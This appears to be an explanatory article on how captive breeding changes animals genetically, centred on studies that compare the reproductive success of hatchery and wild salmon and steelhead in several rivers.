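With U = 1 and equal exchange (a = b), the loss is 63%. If captive-bred animals make up 10% of the wild breeders and the captive population takes half its own breeders from the wild, the loss is 18%. If the captive population takes in no wild animals, it accumulates mutations without limit, and even a small flow of its offspring into the wild eventually drives the wild population's fitness to zero. The loss does not depend on s, the harm done by each mutation, because milder mutations become correspondingly more common.

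The wild population typically suffers half of this eventual loss within 10 to 20 generations, and 90% of it in about four times as long. Lynch and O'Hely estimate that in many vertebrates an adult can leave at most about four adult offspring under good conditions, and a stable population needs two. A loss of more than 50% would then leave the wild population unable to replace itself, although continuing releases might keep its numbers up and hide the problem.

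If the releases stop, selection in the wild starts to remove the harmful variants, and recovery takes several dozen generations. But once a harmful variant has become fixed, meaning no normal version of the gene remains in the population, the population can recover only through new mutations or animals from elsewhere.

Lynch and O'Hely treat adaptation to captivity separately because it can fix harmful variants even in a very large population. In their model, a variant that helps in captivity but harms in the wild takes over both populations if its benefit divided by its harm is greater than roughly b/a, where b is the share of captive breeders born in the wild and a is the share of wild breeders born in captivity. If b is 5% and a is 50%, then b/a is 0.1, and a variant can take over even if it does nearly ten times as much harm in the wild as good in captivity.

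The model predicts the largest losses only when captivity shelters animals completely from selection, which no real programme does. Hatchery salmon, for example, spend most of their lives at sea, where selection still acts on them. If selection in captivity is half as strong as in the wild, the predicted loss is roughly halved, unless almost no wild animals enter the captive population. The formula is most useful for comparing programmes, and it implies that bringing wild breeders into captivity reduces the damage but rarely removes it.

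Reintroduction, unlike supplementation, releases animals where the wild population has disappeared. In *Captive breeding genetics and reintroduction success*, Robert (2009) modelled reintroduction by combining the genetic effects of relaxed selection with the growth or decline of the released population. Project length had the greatest influence on success. An intermediate length was generally best, because short projects release too few animals and long ones put the captive population through too many generations of relaxed selection.

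### Inbreeding and drift

*Genetics and extinction* (Frankham, 2005) plots the loss of genetic variation to drift over 100 generations. In that time, a population with an effective size of 10 loses more than 99% of its variation, and one with an effective size of 25 loses 87%.

Drift changes traits in random directions. If two zoos each take half of the same antelope herd, drift may make one group slightly taller and the other slightly shorter. Selection by similar cages and keepers would tend to change both groups in the same way.

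Inbreeding depression can appear after one mating between siblings, whereas adaptation to captivity needs selection over several generations to have much effect. Inbreeding also lowers fitness in captivity, although good care may hide part of the harm. In a closed population, drift and inbreeding go together. After t generations of random mating the average inbreeding coefficient, F, is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

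The inbreeding coefficient, F, is the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene both descend from the same copy in a founder. When F is higher, harmful recessive variants are more often present in two copies.

Selection can remove some of these variants once inbreeding exposes them, a process called purging. *Long-term exhaustion of the inbreeding load in Drosophila melanogaster* (Pérez-Pereira, Pouso and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual view that rapid inbreeding removes only very harmful variants, while slow inbreeding can also remove milder ones. Good care probably makes purging less effective, because a calf that a vet saves may pass on the variants that made it ill.

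### Fifty generations of captive flies

The fruit-fly experiment described earlier, which tested populations in crowded conditions after 50 generations in captivity, was designed to compare these processes. *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations* reports it in full. Lynn Woodworth, Frankham and two colleagues kept 23 populations at five effective sizes. The last column of the table gives the value of F that the formula predicts.

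| Effective population size | Number of populations | Expected F after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 250 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.05 |

By the end, the small populations had lost fitness in the easy conditions of captivity, while some of the large ones had gained a little. In the crowded conditions, all 23 populations were 64% to 86% less fit than the controls. *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations* reports that the smallest and largest populations did somewhat worse than those in between.

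Woodworth's team explained this as the combined effect of inbreeding and adaptation to captivity, which depend on population size in opposite ways. The smallest populations were highly inbred, which harmed them in both environments. The largest had little inbreeding but had adapted most to captivity, and what helped them in uncrowded bottles handicapped them in crowded ones. Populations of intermediate size suffered less from inbreeding than the smallest and had adapted less than the largest. The crosses between populations, described earlier, also pointed to both causes.

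The evidence for the smallest populations is strong, since there were eight of them and their fitness fell in captivity too. The result for the largest is less secure because it rests on two populations. The formula for cumulative selection also predicts only about 10% more adaptation at an effective size of 500 than at 100, which seems a small difference to outweigh the benefit of lower inbreeding. Larger populations may have had another advantage in adapting, perhaps because they kept rare variants that smaller ones lost.

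The build-up of new mutations is the main rival explanation for the losses in the large populations. Fitness generally falls when experimenters keep very small lines of microbes, invertebrates or plants for many generations and largely prevent selection, as Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024) note in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*. Shabalina and colleagues (1997) reported a similar decline in fruit flies with an effective population size of about 400. Over 30 generations in easy conditions, the flies' fitness, measured under crowding, fell by 2% per generation, which the researchers attributed to new mutations.

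Woodworth's team thought that adaptation to captivity was the more likely cause of that decline. Their own largest populations had lost fitness at nearly the same rate, 1.7% per generation, and a separate study had found no sign of mutation build-up in their flies. According to the blogger senecio7's summary in *mutation accumulation* (2009), that study, by Gilligan and colleagues, found that small populations carried no more harmful variants than large ones, and that captive populations carried about as many as wild ones. Gilligan's team concluded that mutation build-up is not a significant threat to populations with an effective size of 25 or more over the 100 to 200 years that most conservation programmes plan for. According to senecio7's notes on the Woodworth paper, Shabalina's team had not tested directly for extra mutations or kept populations of different sizes, so they could not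 rule out adaptation.

In fruit flies over 50 generations, adaptation and inbreeding therefore seem to matter much more than new mutations. The outcome in vertebrates is harder to predict. Lynch and O'Hely give a range of 0.1 to 1 new harmful mutations per individual, with vertebrates near the top. Chebib and colleagues write that nobody had previously run a replicated experiment of this kind on a vertebrate.

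### How to tell the processes apart

Researchers need wild animals for comparison, tests in both captivity and the wild and, if possible, crosses between separate captive populations to identify the cause of a decline. The table summarises the results they should expect from each process acting alone. Adaptation to captivity includes cases like the salmon eggs, in which relaxed selection lets an opposing pressure change a trait.

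| Process | Speed | Effect of a larger population | Fitness in captivity | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic adaptation to captivity | Can be large within ten generations | Slightly more change | Rises | Captive stock breeds better than wild stock when both grow up in captivity, but worse in the wild |
| Mutation build-up under relaxed selection | Dozens of generations | Little difference | Stays the same | Large and small populations lose similar amounts of fitness in the wild, with no gain in captivity |
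| Mutation build-up through small numbers | Dozens of generations or more | Less change | Falls slowly | Fitness keeps falling long after the population was founded, and crosses between populations restore some of it |
| Inbreeding depression | One generation, if close relatives mate | Less change | Falls | Offspring of unrelated parents recover most of the lost fitness at once |
| Genetic drift | Gradual, at a rate of 1/(2Ne) | Less change | Varies, but tends to fall | Populations with the same founders change in different directions |
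| Plasticity | Within one lifetime | No effect | Rises or falls | The difference disappears when descendants grow up in wild conditions |

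## How much fitness hatchery fish lose in the wild

To measure how much fitness captive-bred animals lose in the wild, researchers must count the offspring of captive-bred and wild animals that breed in the same place at the same time. This is very hard with most species because released animals scatter and nobody can find all their young. It is much easier with the billions of salmon and steelhead that hatcheries release, because the survivors return from the sea to their rivers, often past a dam or weir where staff can trap nearly every adult. The staff take a fin sample for DNA and let the fish continue upstream. Hatcheries often clip or tag their fish before release, so the staff can tell which fish came from a hatchery.

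### Relative reproductive success

Relative reproductive success (RRS) is the number of offspring per hatchery fish divided by the number per wild fish when both spawn in the wild. A value of 1 means the two groups reproduce equally well. A fish counts as wild if its parents spawned in the river, whatever its earlier ancestry.

Suppose 100 hatchery females and 200 wild females spawn above a dam. A few years later, researchers take DNA from 1,000 fish from the next generation and match 150 of them to hatchery mothers and 600 to wild mothers. The hatchery females average 1.5 offspring and the wild females average 3, so the RRS is 0.5. Researchers usually do the same calculation separately for males.

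In this example 250 offspring match none of the 300 females, probably because their mothers got past the trap. DNA tests sometimes assign such fish to the wrong mother. These errors add about the same number of offspring to every female's count, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The standard correction subtracts an amount e from both averages:

RRS = (H − e) / (W − e), where e = (unmatched offspring ÷ possible parents) × b / (1 − b)

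H and W are the average numbers of offspring per hatchery fish and per wild fish, and b is the chance that a test picks a wrong parent when it misses the true one. If b is 10%, e is about 0.09 and the RRS falls from 0.50 to 0.48.

The correction is also small in real data. Bouchard, Wellband and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of stocking at the parr stage on the reproductive fitness*, studied Atlantic salmon in Quebec's Rimouski River. They matched 607 young to 53 hatchery females and 1,860 to 133 wild females, an average of 11.5 young per hatchery female and 14.0 per wild female. The ratio of these averages is 0.82, and the corrected relative reproductive success (RRS) is 0.805.

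RRS counts only fish that survive long enough to return, so deaths between release and spawning don't affect it. It can also leave out deaths in the next generation. Bouchard's team, for example, sampled offspring in their first summer, before they had faced most of the dangers of a salmon's life. The early sampling may not matter much, since two other studies that counted offspring both as juveniles and as returning adults got similar results.

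### Six rivers

Christie, Ford and Blouin (2014) combined 51 estimates of relative reproductive success (RRS) from six studies of four species in *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*. They chose programmes that took their broodstock from the local population, because biologists already knew that old or imported hatchery stocks did badly. On average, the hatchery fish had about half the reproductive success of wild fish, and 46 of the 51 estimates were below 1. Many managers had hoped that hatchery fish with local and mostly wild parents would do nearly as well as wild fish.

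| River | Species | Wild fish in the broodstock | Average RRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenatchee, Washington | Chinook salmon | 30% | 0.45 |
| Umpqua, Oregon | Coho salmon | 50% | 0.64 |
| Hood, Oregon | Steelhead | 100% | 0.74–0.85 |
| Malbaie, Quebec | Atlantic salmon | Nearly all | 0.49 |
| Little Sheep Creek, Oregon | Steelhead | 10% | 0.38 |
| Johnson Creek, Idaho | Chinook salmon | 98% | 0.63 |

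The estimate for the Hood River is a range because anglers caught some of the fish before they could spawn. The lower figure is not corrected for this, and the higher one is calculated as if anglers took only hatchery fish, which probably overcorrects.

These averages are geometric means, in which a halving and a doubling cancel out. If hatchery fish did half as well as wild fish one year and twice as well the next, the geometric mean would be 1, but the ordinary average would be 1.25, and hatchery fish would seem to have the advantage.

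Compared with wild fish of the same sex, hatchery males usually did worse than hatchery females. They did so in 15 of the 21 cases where the reviewers could compare the sexes in the same river and year. Species made less difference. Leaving out both steelhead studies changed the overall average by less than 0.01.

A hatchery can have done harm even when RRS is close to 1. At Minter Creek in Washington, hatchery coho may have outnumbered wild coho by more than 30 to 1 for several decades. Researchers there measured an RRS of 1.01 for males and 0.74 for females, neither significantly different from 1, and suggested that there might be no genetically wild fish left to compare with. Little Sheep Creek probably has a milder version of this problem, because many of its "wild" fish had hatchery ancestors. If hatchery ancestry lowers fitness, the RRS of 0.38 measured there would have been even lower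 against a purely wild population.

Bouchard and colleagues later found that hatchery fish in the Rimouski River had about 76% of the reproductive success of wild fish, which is better than most results in the table. Males that returned after one winter at sea did worst, with an RRS of 0.65. All the hatchery salmon had been released in their first year, at a little over 3 grams. In the Malbaie, fish released even younger had 71% of wild success, but those that stayed in the hatchery until they were ready to go to sea had only 42%. A shorter stay may therefore reduce the loss, although the Rimouski figure comes from a single spawning season.

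### Why small studies can miss a large loss

Most salmon that return to spawn leave no surviving offspring and a few leave many, so a handful of lucky fish can change a year's result.

Christie, Ford and Blouin used simulations to test how much estimates of relative reproductive success (RRS) vary by chance. They gave hatchery fish a true RRS of 0.8 and drew each fish's number of offspring from a skewed distribution like those in real rivers. With 50 returning fish, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 1.3, so a researcher could easily conclude from one such year that hatchery fish did better than wild ones.

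Small samples limit a test's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. In the simulations, tests on fewer than 100 fish were likely to detect only losses as large as 30% to 50%, and even tests on 400 fish had little chance of detecting a 10% loss. Half of the 51 real estimates came from fewer than 250 adults. Hatchery programmes usually try to help declining populations, so the rivers where managers most want to measure fitness loss often have too few fish for an adequate test.

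A finding of "no significant difference" in one river and year is therefore weak evidence that hatchery fish are as fit as wild ones. But low power can't explain the overall deficit. If hatchery and wild fish were equally fit, far more than five of the 51 estimates should have been at or above 1, even allowing for estimates from the same river not being fully independent. When the reviewers pooled each study's data across years for each sex, only one of the 12 confidence intervals extended above 1.

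### More chinook in Johnson Creek

The Nez Perce Tribe started Johnson Creek's first hatchery programme in 1998 to keep the creek's chinook salmon from dying out. Nearly all the broodstock were wild. Hess, Rabe and colleagues (2012), in *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness*, followed the population for two generations. Fish taken into the hatchery left on average 4.7 times as many returning adult offspring as fish that spawned in the creek.

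Hess's team also reported that hatchery fish did about as well as wild fish when they spawned in the creek. The RRS was 1.11 for females and 0.89 for males, and neither differed significantly from 1. But these figures include only parents with at least one returning adult offspring, so they leave out much of the difference that RRS is supposed to measure. Among males, 40% of wild fish but only 31% of hatchery fish were such parents. When the team also counted fish with no returning adult offspring, the RRS was 1.00 for females but only 0.64 for males. For jacks, males that return early at age three, it was 0.32 in the only year with a usable comparison.

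Christie, Ford and Blouin used the figures for all fish, as they did for the other five rivers. Their overall average of 0.63 for the creek looks too low, given that females scored 1.00 and males 0.64. This is probably because they gave more weight to years with many parents, while Hess's team gave more weight to years with many offspring. More than 1,000 fish returned in 2002, and many of the hatchery fish among them left no offspring. The female result therefore depends a good deal on the method of averaging.

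Hess and colleagues argue that a male without offspring can't lower the fitness of the wild population, since he passes on no genes. That is a good reason to look separately at the fish that bred when testing whether interbreeding harms wild fish. The results for these fish were encouraging. Pairs with one hatchery parent had 107% of the reproductive success of wild pairs, and pairs with two had 94%.

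But DNA can identify a pair only if at least one of its offspring survives, so this comparison also misses pairs that failed completely. The sample was also small, and only four of the offspring from 2003 had two hatchery parents. For females that year, the test had a 95% chance of detecting a difference only if the RRS of hatchery pairs was 0.43 or lower. The study is good evidence against a very large effect of interbreeding in the first generation, but it could have missed a moderate one.

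The evidence that the programme produced more fish is stronger. Hess's team traced two years' broodstock through to their grandchildren. These fish had on average 2.0 times as many adult offspring as fish that spawned in the creek, and 1.3 times as many adult grandchildren. About a third of the ratio disappeared once the hatchery's offspring had to breed in the wild, which would fit an RRS of about 0.66. (The average of 4.7 comes from all seven years of broodstock, most of which did better than these two.)

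A hatchery can increase a population even when its fish breed poorly. In the simplest case, it does so over two generations if the first-generation boost in returning offspring, multiplied by the hatchery fish's relative reproductive success (RRS), is greater than 1. With an RRS of 0.5, the hatchery must more than double the number of returning offspring. This calculation ignores competition with wild fish and any harm that later generations inherit, so it gives only the minimum a programme must achieve.

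### The effect on a whole population

Staff at Burrishoole in Ireland have bred Atlantic salmon since the 1960s, mainly from local fish. They release the young to feed at sea and try to recapture them as adults, but some return and spawn in the wild. O'Sullivan, Aykanat and colleagues used DNA to compare the reproductive success of these fish with that of wild salmon in six spawning years between 1977 and 1989 (*Captive-bred Atlantic salmon released into the wild have fewer offspring*, 2020). The captive-bred fish had 36% of the reproductive success of wild fish.

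Relative reproductive success was 0.30 for females and 0.67 for males, the opposite of the usual pattern. The male average is unreliable because the yearly figures range from zero to almost 21, while those for females range only from 0.13 to 0.38. Captive-bred females at Burrishoole carry about 1.4 times as many eggs as wild females, but the eggs are smaller, as at the Canadian salmon farm. The extra eggs evidently did not make up for whatever killed the young.

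The overall RRS of 0.36 may be too low. Staff sampled most captive-bred fish on their way upstream, before spawning, but most wild fish on their way back to the sea. A captive-bred fish that died before spawning would therefore count as having no offspring, while a wild fish that died before spawning might never be sampled. When O'Sullivan and colleagues left out all fish without offspring, the RRS rose to 0.81. This removes the bias but also excludes fish that spawned and left no offspring, so the true value probably lies between 0.36 and 0.81.

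The team then calculated the number of returning adult offspring per potential spawner in the whole population for each year from 1970 to 2012, corrected for crowding, and compared it with the proportion of spawners that were captive-bred. This proportion ranged from 1% to 59% and averaged 15%. At that average, productivity was 9.8% lower than the fitted line predicts for a purely wild population. The relationship was statistically significant but explained only about 11% of the variation between years.

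Simple averaging would produce almost the same drop. If 15% of the spawners have 36% of the success of the rest, average success falls by 9.6% even if the wild fish do no worse than before. The population data therefore support a low RRS, and they don't depend on the uneven sampling that affects the DNA comparison. They do not show that captive-bred fish reduced the number of offspring each wild fish left. Such harm is still possible, for instance if young from both groups compete for the same feeding territories.

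### Older hatchery stocks and farmed salmon

The two lowest averages, 0.36 at Burrishoole and 0.38 at Little Sheep Creek, come from stocks with a long history in hatcheries. Across the six rivers in the table, RRS tends to be higher where more of the broodstock were wild, though the Malbaie is a clear exception. Six rivers are too few to establish a trend, particularly since they differ in species and release methods. But earlier reviews that Christie, Ford and Blouin cite also found that stocks with several generations in a hatchery often do much worse in the wild than newer ones.

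Farmed salmon are a more extreme case, because breeders deliberately select them for traits such as fast growth. Farmed Atlantic salmon had 16% of the lifetime success of wild fish in a Norwegian river where Ian Fleming and colleagues released adults in the 1990s, and 2% in an experiment at Burrishoole that Philip McGinnity and colleagues published in 2003. The farmed strains did far worse than any of the six hatchery stocks in the table, though some of the loss may have come from using fish that were poorly suited to the local river, regardless of how farming had changed them.

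Farmed fish that escape can breed with wild ones, and even if few of these matings succeed, they may matter when escapes are frequent. The Irish Times' *Evidence of interbreeding with farmed fish raises fears for wild salmon* (2026) reported scientists' concern that DNA from escaped stocks could be a damaging evolutionary force in wild populations. Interbreeding shows that farmed fish have left descendants in the wild, but to measure the harm to a wild population, researchers also need to compare how well fish with and without farmed ancestry survive and breed.

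### Wild populations differ in how they take to captivity

Rivers may also differ because some wild populations cope with captivity better than others. Fraser, Walker and colleagues tested this in *Population correlates of rapid captive-induced maladaptation in a wild fish* (2018), using brook trout from nine streams at Cape Race in Newfoundland. The streams lie within about 15 by 10 kilometres, but most populations have been isolated for thousands of years. The researchers bred more than 600 families from wild parents and raised them in the same hatchery conditions for one generation.

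Lifetime success, which combined survival and reproduction, varied fourteenfold among the populations. In one, nearly all the captive-born fish died within eight weeks of using up their yolk, although they had been feeding and growing. Some showed signs of infection.

The effective size of the wild population made little or no difference. Populations with low heterozygosity, whose members carried two different versions of relatively few genes, did worse. This is discouraging for conservation because populations that need rescue have often already lost much of their genetic diversity.

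Fraser and colleagues measured success in the hatchery and never released the fish, so their results can't show which population would have had the lowest RRS in a river. A population that does badly in captivity might even change faster there, because selection is strong when most of the fish die and the survivors differ genetically from the rest. This may have happened among the wild-caught otters in Novosibirsk. However, deaths from an infection or a faulty tank could be largely luck.

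### Alaska's limit on hatchery salmon

These findings have become part of a dispute over how many salmon Alaska's hatcheries should produce. According to Saving Seafood (2026), an industry news site, 11 hatcheries have permits to take 1.39 billion pink salmon eggs, and 15 have permits for 939 million chum salmon eggs. In March 2026 the state's Board of Fisheries voted down three proposals to limit production, including one that would have cut the number of eggs each permit allows by 25%.

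The board also took no action on the Alaska Department of Fish and Game's Proposal 172, which would have prohibited any increase above the levels permitted in 2025. Resolving the scientific uncertainty about how hatchery fish affect wild ones was one of the conditions that might have ended the ban. According to a department memo, hatchery operators had kept their capacity stable since 2019 under an informal agreement. The board expected the department to negotiate a formal extension for another ten years.

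The dispute returned in October, when Irving (2026) reported that the Department of Fish and Game was considering a limit on pink and chum egg takes (*Fish and Game considers cap on pink and chum egg takes*). The department confirmed the limit by early November, and all but one of the state's aquaculture associations signed the agreement, which will last at least five years (Irving, 2026, *Fish & Game confirms pink and chum egg take cap for hatcheries*).

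A cap stops hatcheries from releasing more fish than they do now but doesn't require them to release fewer. The studies of six rivers in the 2014 review are also an imperfect guide to the cap's benefits, because none of them involved pink or chum salmon. The review did mention one experiment with chum in an artificial spawning channel, which gave an RRS of 0.83, but the confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.4 was too wide to distinguish a severe loss from no loss. Even a precise RRS would not be enough to set a limit, because the harm also depends on how many hatchery fish stray into wild rivers and whether their descendants inherit the deficit.

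## Whether the loss is inherited

A hatchery salmon may breed poorly in a river only because of the conditions it was raised in. If so, its wild-born descendants should soon do as well as other fish, and the harm would end shortly after the releases stopped. If the deficit is inherited, every hatchery fish that mates with a wild one also lowers the fitness of later generations.

### Four explanations

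Life in a hatchery changes the individual fish. A hatchery steelhead grows up in a crowded tank on rich food and goes to sea at one year old, while a wild one usually spends two years in its stream. In Washington's Wenatchee River, hatchery chinook tend to spawn further downstream than wild ones, probably because the hatchery releases them there. Fish that spawn downstream leave fewer offspring, and Christie, Ford and Blouin attribute part of the gap in offspring between hatchery and wild fish to this.

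A parent's condition can also affect its young without any difference in genes. The small eggs of fast-growing hatchery steelhead, described earlier, may be an example.

Epigenetic marks are chemical tags on DNA, or on the proteins that package it, that make genes more or less active without changing their sequence. Hatchery conditions might alter these marks in a fish, which might then pass some of the changes to its young through eggs or sperm.

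The remaining possibility is that some gene variants have become more common and others rarer. Selection for success in the hatchery would cause this, and drift would too if the hatchery bred from few parents.

| Explanation | Hatchery fish raised together, some with a hatchery parent | Young with one hatchery and one wild parent | How long the loss lasts in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearing of the individual | No difference | Same as other young raised with them | One lifetime |
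| Parental effects | Those with a hatchery parent differ | Depends on which parent came from the hatchery | Usually one more generation |
| Inherited epigenetic marks | Those with a hatchery parent differ | Can fall halfway | One or more generations |
| Changed gene frequencies | Those with a hatchery parent differ | Usually fall halfway | Until selection in the wild reverses it |

### Two kinds of hatchery fish in the Hood River

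The best-known test took place on the Hood River in Oregon, where every steelhead heading to the spawning grounds had to pass a trap at Powerdale Dam. State biologists sampled the fish there daily from 1991. Araki's team used more than 15,000 of these samples to build a family tree covering three generations of the winter-run population (Araki 2008, *Hatchery Stocking for Restoring Wild Populations*). They matched fish to their parents by comparing eight highly variable stretches of DNA.

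The hatchery started with wild parents from the river, and their offspring had the 15% deficit mentioned earlier. When these offspring returned, the hatchery began to use some of them as broodstock. Staff paired them only with wild fish and continued to pair other wild fish with each other. The offspring of both kinds of pair grew up in the same hatchery at the same time.

Araki, Cooper and Blouin reported in *Science* in 2007 that fish with one hatchery parent left only 55% as many returning offspring as fish with two wild parents (the 2014 review gives 55% to 60%). If ancestry made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Differences in rearing can't explain the gap, because both groups were reared the same way. A parental effect still could, because the hatchery parents had grown up in a hatchery.

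The 2007 study is often cited for its estimate that fitness falls by about 40% per generation in captivity. The team combined the Hood River results with four studies of other local stocks of steelhead, Atlantic salmon and brown trout, and fitted a curve to them:

relative reproductive success = e^(−0.375t)

Here t is the number of generations in a hatchery. The curve falls by 31% per generation, not the 37.5% Araki gives, because 0.375 is the exponent.

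Neither rate seems to hold for long. The Hood River also received steelhead from older hatchery stocks that had spent about ten generations in captivity. A loss of 31% per generation would have left these fish with about 2% of the success of wild fish, and a loss of 40% with less than 1%. They had 8% in the winter run and 33% in the summer run, even though coming from other rivers also put them at a disadvantage. The loss per generation therefore probably shrinks over time, much as the gains of captive fruit flies did.

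The second loss is also puzzlingly large. One generation in the hatchery lowered the fish's success by 15%, and having one hatchery parent then lowered it by another 45%. If the harm came from gene variants with simple additive effects, a single hatchery parent should pass on about half of the first generation's loss, or 7% to 8%. Chance may have exaggerated the difference, or the hatchery parents may have passed on something besides changed gene frequencies.

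### The wild-born offspring

Araki's team also followed fish that had hatched in the river and never lived in a hatchery. Those with two hatchery parents had 37% of the reproductive success of those with two wild parents, and those with one of each had 87%, according to Scientific American's *Watering Down the Fishery Gene Pool*.

These fish had all grown up in the wild, so the hatchery must have affected them through their parents. But the loss again wasn't additive. An additive loss would have put fish with one hatchery parent halfway between the other two groups, at about 69% of the success of fish with two wild parents. Inbreeding might explain why fish with two hatchery parents did so much worse, because hatchery fish come from relatively few families and two of them are more likely to be related. Harmful recessive variants that had become more common in the hatchery would have a similar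 effect.

When Christie, Ford and Blouin wrote their review, this was the only study that had measured the reproductive success of the wild-born offspring of hatchery fish. It supports the view that the loss is inherited, but its exact figures need to be confirmed in other rivers.

### Better in captivity, worse in the river

Even if the loss is genetic, adaptation to captivity may not be the cause. But of the genetic changes described earlier, only adaptation should make hatchery fish better at living in a hatchery.

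In 2012, Mark Christie and colleagues reported that hatchery steelhead from the Hood River do almost twice as well as wild ones when they breed in captivity. They also found that the wild broodstock that did best in the hatchery had offspring that did worst when spawning in the river, which is the trade-off expected if fish adapt to captivity.

Matos pointed out a weakness in the comparison between hatchery and wild broodstock later that year in the same journal (*Maternal Effects Can Inflate Rate of Adaptation to Captivity*). Hatchery mothers might, for instance, produce eggs that do well in hatchery conditions, whatever genes they pass on. This objection is weaker against the comparison among wild broodstock, because all of those mothers had grown up in the wild.

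A similar trade-off appeared in the Wenatchee's chinook salmon, but only in males. The hatchery pairs with the most returning sons tended to have sons that came back younger and smaller, and these sons did badly on the spawning grounds. Males that return early are more likely to survive because they spend less time at sea. But small males in a river have to compete with larger ones for mates, while hatchery workers can pair them with females directly.

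### Other rivers

The closest repeat of the Hood River study used steelhead in the upper Wenatchee. Ford, Murdoch and colleagues (2016), in *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead (Oncorhynchus mykiss)*, sampled 6,200 adults that spawned there between 2008 and 2011 and matched 5,497 young fish against them. The table shows the success of hatchery fish relative to wild fish of the same sex, as a range across the years with usable numbers.

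| Parents of the hatchery fish | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Two wild | 0.80–1.70 | 0.26–0.93 |
| One wild, one hatchery | 0.46–0.54 | 0.24–0.41 |
| Two hatchery | 0.09–0.17 | 0.12–0.17 |

Fish with more hatchery ancestry had fewer offspring, as in the Hood River. Females with one hatchery parent had between 29% and 58% as many offspring as females with two wild parents in the same year. For males, the range was 44% to 90%.

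However, the groups were raised differently. Fish with two wild parents began in a different hatchery complex, spent about a month longer getting used to the local water before release, and mostly went into Nason Creek, one of the better spawning streams. Ford and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for spawning location, body size, age and time of return. Fish with one hatchery parent still did worse than fish with two wild parents in five of the six comparisons by year and sex, but the gap disappeared for males in 2010. Because body size and time of return are partly genetic, adjusting for them may also remove some of the inherited loss.

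The study is also weak evidence of how fast the change happened. Until 1998, the Wenatchee's hatchery steelhead came from broodstock collected elsewhere on the Columbia River, much of it with a long hatchery history. The hatchery parents in the study may have carried genes from that older stock, so the loss could have built up over decades. Ford's team drew the encouraging conclusion that if wild steelhead are still much fitter than hatchery fish after decades of releases, the hatchery fish probably bred too poorly to spread many of their genes into the wild population.

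Two other studies found no effect of broodstock ancestry. Among chinook salmon in the Wenatchee River, hatchery fish with two, one or no hatchery parents had similar success in the wild. In Oregon's Umpqua River, hatchery coho salmon with two hatchery parents did not do significantly worse than those with two wild parents, though there may have been a slight trend in that direction. In both rivers, even the hatchery fish with two wild parents did worse than wild fish.

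These results don't rule out a small inherited loss. But both studies sampled at least 450 adults a year for three years, and based on the power calculations in the 2014 review, samples of that size should have a fair chance of detecting a loss as large as the Hood River's 45%, even with the hatchery fish divided into groups. An inherited loss that severe is therefore probably not universal among hatchery salmon.

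Steelhead may be especially vulnerable to genetic adaptation because hatcheries compress two years of growth into one, which could make selection for fast growth unusually strong. Their average relative reproductive success is not noticeably lower than that of other species, but that average includes the effects of rearing as well as inherited effects. In chinook and coho, more of the deficit may come from rearing and release.

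Rapid growth in a tank can't be the whole explanation, though. Some of the Umpqua coho went into the river as fry that had never eaten hatchery food. When they returned, the males still had only 62% of the breeding success of wild males. The females had 84% of the success of wild females, but that difference could easily be chance. Christie, Ford and Blouin suggest that something may go wrong very early, perhaps as the embryos develop, or because hatchery staff choose the mates, whereas in a river males compete and some never breed.

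### Growth in tanks and survival in streams

The Hood River studies found that fish with hatchery ancestry left fewer offspring but did not show why. Larger young steelhead are more likely to survive at sea, so one hypothesis is that a hatchery selects for traits that make fish grow fast in a crowded tank with plenty of food and no predators. The same traits might be dangerous in a stream with little food and many predators, such as kingfishers.

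Blouin, Wrey and colleagues (2021), in *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster*, tested this with fish from Oregon's Wilson River. They bred 20 families from pairs of wild fish and 20 from pairs of first-generation hatchery fish. They raised some of the young from each family in hatchery tanks and others in two artificial streams with pools, riffles and natural insect prey.

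In the tanks, the offspring of hatchery fish grew about 5 mm (4%) longer by November. In the streams, they were less likely to survive from May to October. Survival also differed greatly by family, from 5 to 36 of the 120 young in each. Because both types of fish shared the same tanks and streams, the differences between them are good evidence that the parents' time in a hatchery affected their young.

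Blouin's team also expected the fastest-growing families in the tanks to survive worst in the streams. The relationship ran in that direction but was weak enough to be chance. Without a clear relationship, faster growth and lower survival could have separate causes. The experiment had no mixed pairs either, so it can't exclude parental effects. If hatchery mothers laid smaller eggs, that alone might have made their fry die more often in the streams, although smaller eggs would not obviously make fish grow faster in tanks.

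The team also tried to weaken selection for growth by cutting the fat in the feed from 18–20% to about 12%, closer to a natural diet. Families still differed in size as much as before, and the offspring of hatchery fish kept their size advantage. The ability to turn fatty food into growth is therefore probably not the main trait under selection.

### Hundreds of genes with different activity

A cell makes RNA copies of a gene when it uses that gene, so researchers can measure how active the gene is by counting the copies. They can do this for thousands of genes at once and compare young fish raised in the same conditions.

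In *A single generation of domestication*, Christie, Marine and colleagues (2016) bred Hood River steelhead, pairing hatchery fish with hatchery fish and wild fish with wild fish. They raised all the offspring in the same hatchery until they had used up their yolk. In 70 offspring from 24 families, 723 genes differed in activity between the offspring of hatchery fish and those of wild fish.

In March 2026, Christie and colleagues published a larger test with steelhead from Oregon's Siletz River. In each of 15 sets, they crossed a hatchery female and a wild female with the same two males, one hatchery and one wild. This produced four families per set: one with two hatchery parents, one with two wild parents, and two mixed families, one with a hatchery mother and one with a hatchery father. They measured gene activity in one male and one female from each family, 120 fish in all.

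Between the offspring of two hatchery parents and the offspring of two wild parents, 385 genes differed. Between the two kinds of mixed family, only five did. (In a similar but smaller comparison in the 2016 study, the numbers were 477 and 51.)

In both kinds of mixed family, those with a hatchery mother and a wild father and those with the reverse, the average activity of the affected genes was about halfway between the levels in families with two hatchery parents and families with two wild parents. Each parent therefore seems to have contributed about equally, which fits ordinary genetic inheritance. If hatchery mothers had passed on the difference through their eggs, young with a hatchery mother would have resembled those with two hatchery parents, and young with a wild mother would have resembled those with two wild parents. The two kinds of mixed family would then have differed in hundreds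 of genes. An effect that came only from fathers would have produced the same number of differences, but the young would have resembled those with two parents of the father's type.

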